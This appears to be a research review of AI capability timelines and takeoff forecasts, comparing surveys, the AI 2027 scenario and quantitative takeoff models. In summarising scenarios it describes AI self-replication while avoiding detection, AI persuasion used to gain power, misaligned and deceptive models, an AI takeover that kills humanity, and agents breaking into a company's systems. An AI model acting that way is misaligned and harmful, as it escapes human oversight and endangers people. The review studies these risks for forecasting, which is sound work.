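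Alexander's gap ends with deployment, so it is most relevant to whether AI could take control through people and computers. An AI that did half the world's knowledge work would have access to officials, money and company systems, while an equally capable AI that few people used would have to gain that access first. Under his median forecast, people would have up to a decade to notice problems while AI spreads. But an AI could become dangerous long before it did half of all knowledge work, especially if governments and armies adopted it first.

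Alexander is much less sure of the step from AGI to something far stronger. He calls the speed of AI self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking, because nobody has seen what happens when there is far more AI talent than computing power to run its experiments. He thinks self-improvement could fizzle out or accelerate steeply. This uncertainty also explains why he can help write a scenario with a nine-month takeoff and still put his median for AGI in 2034.

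Christiano estimates a similar interval, of years rather than decades, while Lee's views imply about a decade or half a century, depending on whether a catastrophe needs robots. Researchers at AI companies and universities also seem to agree more about the order of AI advances than about their speed. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a set of interviews, found a shared expectation that AI would first speed up programming, then take over parts of research, and finally run whole research cycles. The participants differed greatly on when an intelligence explosion would happen and how quickly.

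### Measuring from 2026

If the interval began with the hacking results of 2026, these forecasts imply comparable estimates of its length. The table treats each milestone as though it were the full combination.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Even chance by | Years after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | 8 |
| AI Impacts participants, 2024 | Machines better than humans at every task | 2042 | 16 |
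| Forecasting Research Institute experts | AGI in non-physical work | About 2057 | 31 |
| AI Impacts participants, 2024 | Machines better than humans at every occupation | 2098 | 72 |

The institute's milestone is easier to reach than AI Impacts' task milestone because it doesn't require robots and allows the AI to cost more than a person, yet its forecast date is fifteen years later. This may be partly because the institute's panel has to agree that AGI exists, but the experts in the two groups also seem to disagree about AI.

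All four lengths could be far too long as estimates of this interval. A LessWrong commenter on AI Impacts' announcement of its 2023 survey results objected that AI could kill everyone before machines reached either of the survey's milestones. If so, the survey dates are better read as late estimates of when AI would have enough ability to do this than as forecasts of the danger itself.

### Who answers the questions

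The choice of respondents can change the answer as much as the wording does. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked American adults and staff at the AI company Anthropic the same questions. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, as did 39% of the public. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their own work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

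Anthropic's staff see new models early, so they may be better informed. They also chose to join a company that expects rapid progress, and they profit if it happens. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* similarly argues that people who expect AGI to be far away have less reason to work on AI risk, so a survey of the field's leaders will miss many of the sceptics.

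The large academic surveys probably lean the other way. AI Impacts recruits people who publish at research conferences, and AI companies publish less there than they used to. According to Portfolio, the organisers think researchers at the leading companies are underrepresented in the 2024 survey, which only about 10% of those invited answered. Its answers were more than eighteen months old when they were published.

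Smaller and newer polls give shorter intervals. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security professionals for *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, a member of the think tank's team says that most respondents expect AGI-like systems within a few years, with superintelligence close behind. No other survey here comes as near to a short interval, but the think tank notes that 93% of the respondents had already worked on AI policy, strategy or risk.

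Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a poll of 103 AI researchers conducted by the technology site Cybernews in October 2026. About 22% thought AGI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. Only 6% thought superintelligence existed, and at least a third expected it to take six years or more. If everyone who thought superintelligence existed also thought AGI did, then about one researcher in six thought AGI existed but superintelligence did not. For this group, the gap is already at least as long as the time since AGI arrived, a minimum that the other respondents' answers do not provide.

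## The order of capabilities in scenario forecasts

Survey respondents usually date one milestone at a time, so their answers rarely show how one skill helps lead to the next. Scenario writers have to put the skills in order and give a reason for each step. *AI 2027* does this in the most detail, and by December 2026 enough time had passed to check its early steps. It implies an interval of two years between the first dangerous capability and the full combination, while other scenarios imply four years, fourteen years or several decades. Part of that spread comes from whether governments step in, and much of the rest depends on how far training in one field improves a system's skill in others.

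### Each skill and its date

The dates below come from the story's race ending, in which the leading company, OpenBrain, never slows down. Agent-1 to Agent-5 are OpenBrain's successive models.

| Date in the story | Skill | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Cyber offence | Agent-1 is a good hacker |
| Late 2025 | Help with bioweapons | Agent-1 could give terrorists substantial help with designing them |
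| January 2027 | Self-replication | Agent-2 might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection |
| February 2027 | Cyber offence | Agent-2 is a little worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies can work at once |
| March 2027 | Coding | Agent-3 is a superhuman coder |
| August 2027 | Research automation | Superhuman AI researcher |
| November 2027 | Persuasion | Agent-5 is better at company politics than any group of humans |
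| December 2027 | All mental skills | Superintelligence |
| End of 2028 | Robotics | Factories make a million robots a month |

The story's list of milestones puts the superhuman AI researcher in August 2027, but Agent-4, the model that reaches that level, first appears in the September chapter. The one-month difference matters here because it is a quarter of the time left before superintelligence.

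AI 2027 gives persuasion no milestone of its own. In August 2027 American officials worry that an AI could run propaganda campaigns that beat intelligence agencies, and in October a newspaper reports on tests of Agent-4's persuasive ability. The table lists November because that is when an AI first uses persuasion to gain power. AI 2027 deliberately avoids claiming that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything.

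AI 2027 describes two levels of AI help with bioweapons. Agent-1 can help in late 2025 because it has expert knowledge of every field and can browse the web. The government does not fear for civilisation until July 2027, when an outside tester retrains Agent-3-mini. The interval could start at either date, and the choice changes its length by more than a year and a half.

The gaps between steps first shrink and then grow. The superhuman coder arrives about fifteen months after Agent-1's hacking, the superhuman researcher five months later, an AI vastly better than the best researcher three months after that, and superintelligence one month later. The gaps shrink because each model speeds up the research that produces its successor. The later gaps are longer because AIs that already surpass humans at mental work still need factories and people's trust. A year passes before robots arrive in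 large numbers, and another year and a half before the AIs kill humanity. *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview with one of the scenario's forecasters, has a segment on why the takeover takes so long.

People outside OpenBrain would see a different sequence. In *AI 2027*, only about 200 of the company's staff and 50 government officials know what Agent-2 can do, apart from the spies. OpenBrain offers the public nothing better than Agent-1 and its cheaper version until July 2027, when it releases Agent-3-mini, which is better than the typical OpenBrain employee. Models are best at AI research, the work that companies have most reason to keep private, so public understanding falls further behind as the models improve. The public has five months between the release of Agent-3-mini and superintelligence, compared with the nine months insiders have between the superhuman coder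 and superintelligence.

### How far one skill carries over to another

Suppose a company has an AI that hacks as well as an expert, and that persuasion, research and robot control would each take two years of work from scratch. If the company worked on all three at once, it would have the full set in two years. If training for coding and hacking had already done three quarters of the work on each, it would need only six months. If that training had helped with persuasion and research but not robot control, the company would still need two years. The interval therefore depends mostly on the skill that benefits least from carry-over.

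Strong carry-over is also one reason arrival dates might be highly correlated. In the bell-curve model of five capabilities, high correlation shortened the expected interval from a decade to about a year.

*AI 2027* claims that Agent-1's training in coding also makes it a good hacker. This is plausible, since finding a security flaw mostly requires understanding code, and a program can check whether an attack worked. Coding and hacking also improved quickly together in 2026, which fits the claim but does not prove it, because companies can train models on hacking directly.

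The case for carry-over to other skills is weaker, even within the story. *AI 2027* gives three reasons why Agent-1 is so good at helping with AI research: OpenBrain concentrated on that skill, it had its own large body of code to train on, and automatic feedback is easy to provide for coding. None of the three helps much with persuasion or robotics. When Agent-1 is weak in an obscure programming language, OpenBrain generates extra training data in that language. It also designs a course to teach the model to use Slack. If an AI that codes well needs extra training for another programming language, it probably needs much more for politics.

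Once Agent-3 has automated coding, OpenBrain uses it to build training environments for the skills the model still lacks, including research taste and working in large groups, so the story does not depend on skills spreading by themselves. Earlier environments gave the model some computer chips and instructions for an experiment. The new ones give it a few hundred chips, an internet connection and a research problem, and require it to cooperate with a thousand copies of itself. More impressive results receive higher scores.

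*AI 2027* describes models improving through a method called iterated distillation and amplification, which requires a way to judge their answers. A company first spends a lot of extra computation on a problem, for example by letting the model think longer or choosing the best of many attempts, and then trains a new model to reach the same answer with less computation. Repeating the two steps produced superhuman play at the game of Go. Early versions also worked for mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers. In the scenario, the models of early 2027 have become good enough at judging less clear-cut work for the method to improve them at many other tasks.

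Most of the disagreement about spacing is over whether AI systems can judge messy work reliably. If they can, a company can turn almost any skill into something like a coding exercise, and the remaining capabilities could arrive within months of one another. If they can't, the method would keep improving programming and hacking, while research and persuasion would improve only as fast as experiments and human reactions allow.

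After that, the models in the story get steadily better at learning. Agent-4 can learn any particular person's skills, but it needs about 4,000 times as much computation as the person's brain used. Agent-5 can quickly surpass top experts in other fields by teaching itself from easily available material. By then carry-over is nearly complete, so superintelligence can follow one month after an AI that is vastly superhuman only at AI research.

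### Does persuasion come along with general intelligence?

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander argues that persuasion would not lag behind other AI capabilities. He treats charm as an ordinary human skill and suggests that the most charming people learn more from fewer social encounters. He thinks an AI that learned efficiently would gain the skill in the same way, and he finds it odd to expect a system that can invent starships to be helpless in conversation.

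He also argues that the most charming person alive is not at a natural limit of charm. If there were a limit near the top human level, many people would be clustered just below it. Instead, a few people are far more charming than everyone else, just as a few sprinters are far faster, which suggests that the top level depends on how many people there are.

This argument makes it likely that an AI could become more skilled than the best humans, but it gives little indication of how quickly. An AI can learn within minutes whether a hacking attempt worked, while a politician may take months to decide whether to trust an adviser and may never explain why. Alexander himself reports that the writers ended up only "weakly predicting" superhuman persuasion, and that the plot would change little without it.

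The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI develops one kind of persuasive ability early. Their AI systems outperformed champion debaters largely because of the volume of their output, which a model can produce without special training in politics. The experiments did not test the different task of winning officials' confidence over many months.

### Why messy research is a harder test

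The best evidence against strong carry-over comes from Redwood Research, which found that AI systems did months of useful work on easily checked software projects but little more than a week's worth, at best, on research that needed judgement. It also expects their judgement to improve more slowly.

If that difference persisted, research automation could trail coding by years. But *AI 2027* also expects judgement to lag. In January 2027 Agent-2 nearly matches the top human experts at designing and running experiments, but its research taste only matches that of a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist. In June the best human researchers still contribute ideas and planning, and research would slow by half without people. The results from early 2026 therefore fit the scenario up to its superhuman coder. They count against it only if the weakness lasts after coding is fully automated, because in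 the scenario it is gone within five months.

*AI 2027* also adjusts for the messiness of real work when it forecasts the arrival of the superhuman coder. It estimates that such a system would need a time horizon of a bit more than a year on METR's tidy test tasks, at an 80% success rate, but perhaps only four months on real work. A model's time horizon on the tidy tasks would then be about three times its horizon on real work. Redwood Research found a much larger difference, although the two comparisons do not measure the same thing.

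A detail in *AI 2027* suggests that skills can fail to carry over even between neighbouring fields. Agent-3 is worse at alignment research than at research on making AI more capable, because OpenBrain has trained it on a lot of capability research and hardly any alignment research, and because alignment is harder to train when success is harder to recognise. If this is right, AI could gain the dangerous skills together and the skill of making AI safe only later. A short interval would then be worse than its length implies, since AI systems could do little of the safety work that people had no time to do.

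On the evidence so far, skill carries over strongly between coding and hacking, but it is still uncertain how much carries over from coding to research judgement. Coding skill probably carries over only weakly to robotics, because robots need mechanical parts and factories that coding practice cannot replace.

### Scenarios that spread the skills out

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a much slower scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. *AI 2040* recommends a course of action instead of predicting one. In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, so the interval from then to superintelligence is about four years without the governments' action and about fourteen with it.

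The extra ten years come from two governments cooperating to slow the same technology, so a high degree of carry-over between skills does not by itself force a short interval. Carry-over does make a slowdown more urgent, because without one less time would pass between the first alarming skill and the last. Cooperation between rivals is a demanding assumption. In *AI 2027*, China has an obvious interest in an arms control treaty by August 2027, but its approaches to American diplomats fail. The AI Futures Project calls its plan the least bad one it knows of and considers it plausible enough to aim for.

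Progress might also slow by itself. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out five core scenarios, each with two possible paths, and sorts them partly by the speed of progress. In the fast scenarios, AI-automated research quickly leads to fully autonomous agents that can do almost anything. In the gradual ones, progress levels off and companies build narrower systems for particular uses.

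That division resembles the dispute over carry-over. Separate narrow systems might excel at hacking, persuasion and laboratory work without any one system combining all three skills. The interval might then never end for a forecaster who requires a single dangerous system, but for one who counts a whole population of systems, as Carlsmith's cases allow, it could still end once people or software combined them.

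CFG's other variable, whether one organisation controls advanced AI or many compete, affects how likely someone is to combine dangerous tools. A single organisation can refuse to combine them, but if many compete, someone may do so without permission. CFG also argues that openly released models help prevent power from concentrating but require strong defences against misuse.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known case for slow change. They expect the transformative effects of AI to take decades, because companies have to turn new methods into products, organisations have to change how they work, and people in high-stakes settings insist on testing a system carefully before they rely on it. They also doubt that superintelligence is a useful idea, so they give no date for it to compare with December 2027.

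They argue that test performance does not carry over strongly to practice, since an AI can pass a bar exam without being able to do a lawyer's job. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The results from Hackenburg and colleagues bear on this prediction but do not refute it, because changing a stranger's view of a policy for a few weeks is very different from getting someone to act against their interests.

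Slow progress would affect both the length of the interval and the capabilities that mark its end. Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes a slow scenario in which AIs that are 30% smarter try to automate a world that AIs 25% smarter have already reorganised. Defenders there would have tools nearly as good as any attacker's, so the level of capability needed for a catastrophe would keep rising.

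| Scenario | End point | Implied interval |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Superintelligence, December 2027 | About 2 years |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | A million robots a month, end of 2028 | About 3 years |
| AI Futures Project, without government action | Superintelligence, 2030 | About 4 years |
| AI Futures Project, with government action | Superintelligence, 2040 | About 14 years |
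| *AI as Normal Technology* | Transformative effects across society | Decades |
| CFG, gradual scenarios | None for a single system if progress stays level | Open-ended |

The first two rows count from Agent-1's hacking in late 2025, and the others count from the real hacking results of 2026.

### How the predicted order has fared

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and estimated that real progress had run at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. If that rate had applied since publication in April 2025 and continued, the superhuman coder would arrive between May and December 2027 instead of in March, and superintelligence would follow between spring 2028 and early 2029. A uniform slowdown of this size would lengthen the interval between them only slightly, from nine months to between ten and thirteen.

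Assuming a uniform slowdown may understate the forecast's error. *AI 2027* notes that if a superhuman coder arrives later, the takeoff would also be longer, because difficulty in reaching that milestone suggests the next ones will be harder too. The group's newer scenario gives a date of 2030, later than any steady pace between 70% and 90% would give.

Several predictions about order have held. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario correctly predicted the rise and quick dominance of coding agents in early 2026. He helped write the scenario, so he is not neutral, but Redwood Research's results from the same period support his claim for easily checked software. Research judgement lagged behind coding, as predicted.

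AI hacking skill has developed on schedule or slightly early. *AI 2027* predicted that Agent-1 would match a top professional team on hacking exercises that take such a team four hours. By spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was completing every AISI task that takes an expert eight hours or more. The tests differ, and matching a team is harder than matching one expert, but the skill clearly did not arrive later than forecast.

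Persuasion came earlier in the order of capabilities than AI 2027 forecast. The conversations in which AI systems beat champion debaters began in October 2025, about when Agent-1 learns to hack in the scenario and two years before persuasion matters to its plot. This error may matter little to the forecast, since Agent-5's rise requires only a lobbyist's political skill. On that view, AI systems in 2026 already have enough skill but lack access to powerful people and their trust.

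The scenario may be most wrong about accidents. In the story, models of late 2025 no longer cause incidents as extreme as the chatbot scandals of 2023 and 2024. The feared disasters never happen, and by December 2027 the public dismisses people who still give warnings. The first public alarm about a misaligned model comes from a leaked memo in October 2027. In reality, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, more than a year before the fictional memo and before anyone had built a superhuman coder. People therefore have a real case to study at a stage when in the story they have only laboratory demonstrations and a few deceptive answers.

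Kokotajlo's earlier record also supports taking the order seriously. In a scenario he wrote in August 2021, he anticipated chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in text, and American export controls on AI chips. *AI 2027* acknowledges that the scenario got many things wrong.

None of this yet tests the short gaps between capabilities at the centre of the forecast. AI 2027 states that its predictions through 2026 mostly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, and that its uncertainty grows substantially afterwards, when AI starts to speed up its own development. Accurate predictions for 2025 and 2026 therefore support the extrapolated trends, but are much weaker evidence that AI systems will learn to judge messy research within five months of mastering code.

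### What one storyline can show about a gap

*AI 2027* was written one period at a time, then scrapped and rewritten from scratch. It also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a situation by taking the roles of those involved, and on comments from more than a hundred people. This process can expose a missing step that a single median date would hide. For example, the writers had to say how Agent-3 acquires research taste, so readers can easily see that the story needs a reliable judge of messy work.

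A story can also separate the effect of a decision from the effect of the technology. The two endings share every event up to the oversight committee's vote on Agent-4, which is already a superhuman researcher by then. The vote changes who controls the later systems, so the endings differ because of that choice and its consequences, not because skills arrived in a different order before it.

A scenario made of likely steps can still be unlikely as a whole. If the order has five steps and each has a 70% chance of happening as described, given the steps before it, the whole sequence has a 17% chance. Another scenario could keep the same events up to March 2027 but have research judgement take four more years. Superhuman AI programmers and hackers would then exist for years before an AI could fully automate research in 2031. That scenario is just as coherent, and choosing between the two requires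 evidence about how well AI systems judge messy work.

The story also shows the most likely year rather than the median. *AI 2027* reports that its authors' medians for the superhuman coder ranged from 2028 to 2030 at the time of publication, while the most likely year was 2027 or 2028. The most likely date comes before the median because a delay could last for decades, but an early arrival can only be early by a few years.

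The forecast of a nine-month takeoff assumes that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Someone who expects the coder in 2030 cannot just add nine months, because the reasoning behind the forecast implies that a later start makes a longer takeoff more likely.

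## Automated research as the main reason to expect a short interval

The nine months between superhuman coder and superintelligence in *AI 2027* depend mainly on the claim that AI systems doing AI research will help to build better AI systems, which will then do the research even faster. If the claim is right, every missing capability will arrive sooner than it would at the human pace of research, and the gaps between capabilities will shrink. Forecasters have quantified the claim, and since November 2026 they have also been able to compare it with measurements from inside an AI company.

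### How faster research shortens the interval

Suppose three skills AI still lacks are two, five and ten years away at the pace of human researchers. The last would arrive eight years after the first. If AI help made research five times faster, the skills would arrive after about five months, one year and two years, and the last would follow the first by 19 months. A constant speed-up shortens every gap in the same proportion, even if nobody has learned anything new about the hardest skill.

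With feedback, the speed-up itself grows. One round goes like this:

1. A company uses its AI systems to write code and run experiments, so its researchers learn more each month.
2. The company uses what they learned to train a more capable system on the same computers.
3. The new system takes over more of the research, and the next round begins.

The next round may be shorter or longer than the last. The new system works faster, but researchers have already found the easiest improvements, so the remaining ones take more work. Progress accelerates if AI help grows faster than the difficulty, but if the difficulty grows faster, progress slows until the company buys more computers. Forecasters disagree mostly about which of these will happen and for how long.

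The forecasts mainly concern software, the algorithms and data that turn computing power into capable AI. A company can apply a better algorithm almost at once, while a better chip takes a long time to produce in quantity. Faster software research would speed up progress in hacking, persuasion, research judgement and robot control software much more than it would speed up robot manufacturing. It is therefore a stronger reason to expect a short interval if AI could cause a catastrophe by acting only through people and computers.

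### AI 2027's takeoff calculation

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) explains the reasoning behind the scenario's pace. It assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that the company then gets no more computing power for training. Between the superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence, it adds a milestone called the superintelligent AI researcher. The gap between this system and the company's best human researcher is twice the gap between the best human researcher and the median one.

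For each step they estimate two things. The human-only time is how long the company's human researchers would need to make the step without AI help. The research multiplier is how many times faster software progress runs with AI help than without it. The multiplier rises during each step, so the calendar time for a step with human-only time *H* and a multiplier that grows exponentially from *a* to *b* is:

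Calendar time = (*H* / *a*) × (1 − *a* / *b*) / ln(*b* / *a*)

The first factor is the time the step would take if the multiplier stayed at its starting value. The rest shortens that time to account for the multiplier's growth during the step. For the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher, four years of human work would take 0.8 years at a constant multiplier of 5. The multiplier's growth halves that to 0.4 years.

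| Step | Human-only time | Research multiplier | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 0.40 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.30 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |
| Whole takeoff | 118 years | 5 to 2,000 | About 10 months |

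Each step needs several times more human work than the one before but takes less time, because the multiplier grows faster than the work. If the multiplier stayed at 5, the same 118 years of work would take 23.6 years. If a superhuman coder never became a better researcher, the interval would therefore last decades, even though the coder wrote all the company's code.

The multiplier has to stop rising at some point. If it follows the forecast up to a ceiling and then stays there, the same formula can be used to calculate how much the result depends on the ceiling.

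| Ceiling on the multiplier | Superhuman coder to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 23.6 years |
| 25 | 5.0 years |
| 100 | 1.7 years |
| 250 | 1.1 years |
| 2,000 | 10 months |

Most of the shortening happens before the multiplier reaches 100. Kokotajlo and Lifland similarly say that their story would go much the same with a ceiling of 1,000. A sceptic who wants to defend an interval of many years therefore has to argue that the ceiling is well below 100, not just that one exists.

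### Where the inputs come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland base their four-year estimate for the first step on several cases. They give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for AI. Otherwise, the missing skills might need only better training exercises, which they think human engineers could build in one to four years. Or they might need far more computing power or a scientific advance, either of which could take two to fifteen years. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubt that gaining the skills would take decades, since AI research has overcome many similar obstacles in the past ten years.

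The later times assume diminishing returns, with each doubling of total research effort improving AI researchers by the same proportion. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that AI would match the company's median researcher after about ten years of research at a human pace, and its best researcher after another five. Total effort grows by half over those five years, from 10 years to 15. The next gap is twice as large, so total effort has to grow by half two more times, to almost 34 years, which takes 19 more years. The same reasoning, with allowances for uncertainty, gives 95 years for the last step.

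There is less evidence for the multipliers. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder would write code about a hundred times faster, but that waiting for experiments to finish would cancel most of the gain. They list ways a company could use faster coding to get more out of its computers, such as giving one team all the computers for a while, running smaller experiments and catching bugs before they waste a run. Their guesses for the gain from each multiply to 5.8, which they round down to 5.

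Kokotajlo and Lifland used three methods to estimate how much a superhuman AI researcher would speed up progress. Multiplying separate guesses gave 417, which they rejected as too high. The other two methods relied on small surveys and gave 26 and 24. One survey asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies how much faster progress would be if the company had 30 AI copies of each person, working 30 times as fast. The answers ranged from about 1.5 to 20, with a typical value of 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled that figure because the question covered progress from bigger computers as well as from software, and raised it again because their AI researchers would all match the company's best. The other survey, which only six people answered, asked how much researchers would slow down with a tenth of their computing power.

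The calculation also supports the scenario's dates less strongly than its place beside the story suggests. Lifland told AXRP that the group finished the takeoff forecast late, when changing the pace of the story would have taken a lot of rewriting. The forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones, but the writers mainly used it to explain reasoning they already had.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch to estimate the first two steps. The forecasters' combined median was about half a year for the first step and one year for the second, while Kokotajlo and Lifland's own simulation gives 0.3 years for each. The forecasters accepted the same framework but made different guesses, so they expected a noticeably slower, though still quick, takeoff.

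### From three months to beyond 2100

When Kokotajlo and Lifland ran the calculation many times with uncertain inputs, the median date for superintelligence was April 2028, 13 months after the superhuman coder. The middle 80% of results ranged from June 2027 to after 2100. The median times for each of the three steps add up to only nine months.

The extra months arise because each step has a long right tail, which is also why the Metaculus medians do not add up.

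The tail is so long because a single guess affects both of the last two steps. If human researchers needed ten years rather than five to get from median-level AI to best-researcher level, total effort would have to double instead of growing by half, and then double twice more for the next gap. The table shows the time from superhuman researcher to superintelligence for different values of that guess, with the multipliers held at their medians.

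| Human-only time from median-level to best-level AI researcher | Superhuman researcher to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 weeks |
| 5 years (median) | 5 months |
| 10 years | 1.9 years |
| 25 years | 36 years |

Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for this input is 1 to 25 years, so their reasoning allows both an interval too short for anyone to act in and one longer than a career. The long end is probably too long, because the calculation leaves out the computers that companies would add during those 36 years. The short end leaves out the time needed to train each new model.

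Critics of the models behind *AI 2027* have complained that some of the most important guesses had no error bars. The complaint is fair for the takeoff calculation, which treats the multipliers as known, a limitation Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge. Defenders answer that forecasts of unprecedented events always involve guesswork and should not have to meet the standards of physics. That is a reasonable defence of using guesses, but it doesn't justify presenting the median of "about a year" without its range, which extends beyond 2100 and makes the claim much weaker.

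### The AI Futures Model and its three stages

The group replaced the calculation in December 2025. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers the whole path from current systems to superintelligence, and it includes growth in computing power. It has three stages:

- **Automating coding.** The model extends METR's time-horizon trend until it reaches an automated coder, while allowing for AI help and for slower growth in computing power and staff.
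- **Automating research taste.** AI systems learn to choose, design and interpret experiments as well as the best human researcher, at which point a company no longer needs human researchers.
- **The intelligence explosion.** AI systems do all the research on their own successors until they approach the limits of intelligence or run short of computing power.

Research taste matters most after the first stage. Once coding takes almost no time or labor, a company can code experiments as fast as it can think of them, and its supply of computers limits how many it can run. Better code then adds little, but better taste still helps because the company learns more from each experiment.

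The model's central quantity is the ratio between the lengths of successive doublings of the research multiplier. If the multiplier takes two months to double after AI has automated all research, and only taste improves from then on, this ratio determines how long the next doublings take.

| Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 30% shorter (ratio 0.7) | 6 months |
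| The same (ratio 1) | 20 months |
| 20% longer (ratio 1.2) | 4 years 4 months |

The ratio was about 0.7 in the calculation behind *AI 2027*. It is 1.2 in the new model with Lifland's median estimates, so better taste alone does not produce an explosion. The ratio falls below 1 in 38% of the simulations and below 0.7 in 17%.

The ratio depends on how much more a top researcher gets from an experiment than a median one, how quickly AI's research taste improves, and how quickly good ideas become harder to find. The group attributes most of the change to how quickly taste improves. It previously inferred this speed from a guess about how long humans alone would take. For the new model, it looked at how long AI systems had taken to go from weak to strong human performance on various measures.

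Takeoff can still be fast when the ratio is above 1, because computing power keeps growing and coding keeps improving. The model gives a 38% chance of getting from superhuman coder to superintelligence as quickly as the old median. Taste improves as fast as in the old calculation in fewer than half as many runs.

Lifland then adjusted the results by judgement. With his estimates, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence follows the automated coder within a year, which he raised to 30%, and a 43% chance that it follows within three years, which he raised to 60%. His main reason was that the model leaves out AI systems that design chips, run chip factories and automate the wider economy, all of which could matter within a year or two.

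Kokotajlo also shifted his forecast towards faster takeoffs, though he trusts the model less on this than on when the automated coder will arrive. In the simulations, an early superhuman coder usually comes with a fast takeoff. Among runs where it arrives in 2027, 35% have a ratio below the old one, about twice the share in all runs. But Kokotajlo suspects that a late arrival might bring an extremely fast takeoff, because companies would have built up enormous computing power by then. If he is right, a forecaster who postpones the automated coder to the mid-2030s should expect a shorter interval after it, the opposite of what *AI 2027* suggested.

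The December model also corrected errors in its predecessor, nearly all of which had made progress look faster. The old forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive had not properly accounted for diminishing returns to software research, and a bug had exaggerated how much early AI systems would help. Together with other changes, the corrections moved the median arrival date about three to five years later.

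The next revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026), forecast a slower takeoff still. It accounted for the time a company needs to train a new model before it benefits from a better algorithm, which makes the fastest takeoffs less likely. Halstead, who contributed his own forecasts for the first time, also worried about unknown delays that no simple model would include, so he set a minimum takeoff of six months in a quarter of his simulations. He also capped takeoff at two, five or ten years in many simulations, to allow for AI-built chips.

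The August update also reported early evidence about taste. Unpublished results from P-Zero Research put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 level with expert humans on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. Earlier in the year, Redwood Research had found AI judgement weak on open-ended research. Both findings can be true, since a model may judge well where the answer can be checked and poorly elsewhere. The length of takeoff depends on how well models judge open-ended research.

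### How other models estimate the same thing

Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI takeoff, presented the best-known earlier model in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*. It defines AGI as AI that can readily do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. The model splits research into many tasks and estimates how much more effective computing power AI would need to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. This gap roughly corresponds to the interval, since AI is already useful at the start of the gap and can replace researchers by the end.

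Davidson's work describes the returns to research effort with a number, *r*, which is how many times the value of AI research labour doubles when total effort doubles. Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. Each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the previous one, so estimates of *r* convert into the ratio that the AI Futures Project uses.

| Estimate | *r* | Each doubling, compared with the one before |
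|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025 | 4 | 0.59 |
| The same calculation, as the AI Futures Project later described it | 1.56 to 2.77 | 0.78 to 0.64 |
| Davidson, 2022 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Davidson, by early 2025 | 1.2 | 0.89 |
| AI Futures Model, median | About 0.8 | 1.2 |

The last row is only roughly comparable to the others because it leaves out gains from coding. The table still shows how much estimates have moved in a few years. Kokotajlo and Lifland originally argued that Davidson's figure was too low, but their group's newer median for taste alone is lower than his figure.

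Kokotajlo and Lifland disagreed with Davidson about how to measure improvement in algorithms. One measure is how much less computing power modern algorithms need to match an AI from 2015. Another is how much more computing power the algorithms of 2015 would need to match a modern AI, which might be an enormous amount. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare this to chess, where a grandmaster could study for billions of years without playing as well as the top programs. Davidson doubles his estimate to allow for such gains, but they think this is too little. Nobody can run the second measurement, so the choice depends on judgement.

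Davidson's forecasts are much more modest than the scenario's. In 2023 he gave a 65% chance that AI would keep accelerating its own software progress after full automation, typically increasing effective computing power a hundredfold to a thousandfold. By early 2025 he gave a 50% chance that automated research would compress three years of normal progress into one. Later work by Davidson and Houlden focuses on how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run at the same level of performance. The AI Futures Project prefers to measure research taste, and points out that its model can include growth in computing power.

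Epoch AI's GATE model predicts a slower takeoff. Investment drives software research in the model, so a better AI does not directly speed up its own improvement. GATE also caps total software gains at a factor of 10,000, compared with Davidson's default of a trillion. Two Epoch researchers, Erdil and Barnett, argue that *r* is probably near or below 1 once they account for the need for experiments and data, and that software would improve less than tenfold. They add that research explains only about a fifth of the growth in output per worker, while machines and equipment explain most of the rest. They therefore expect AI to create most of its value by doing ordinary jobs.

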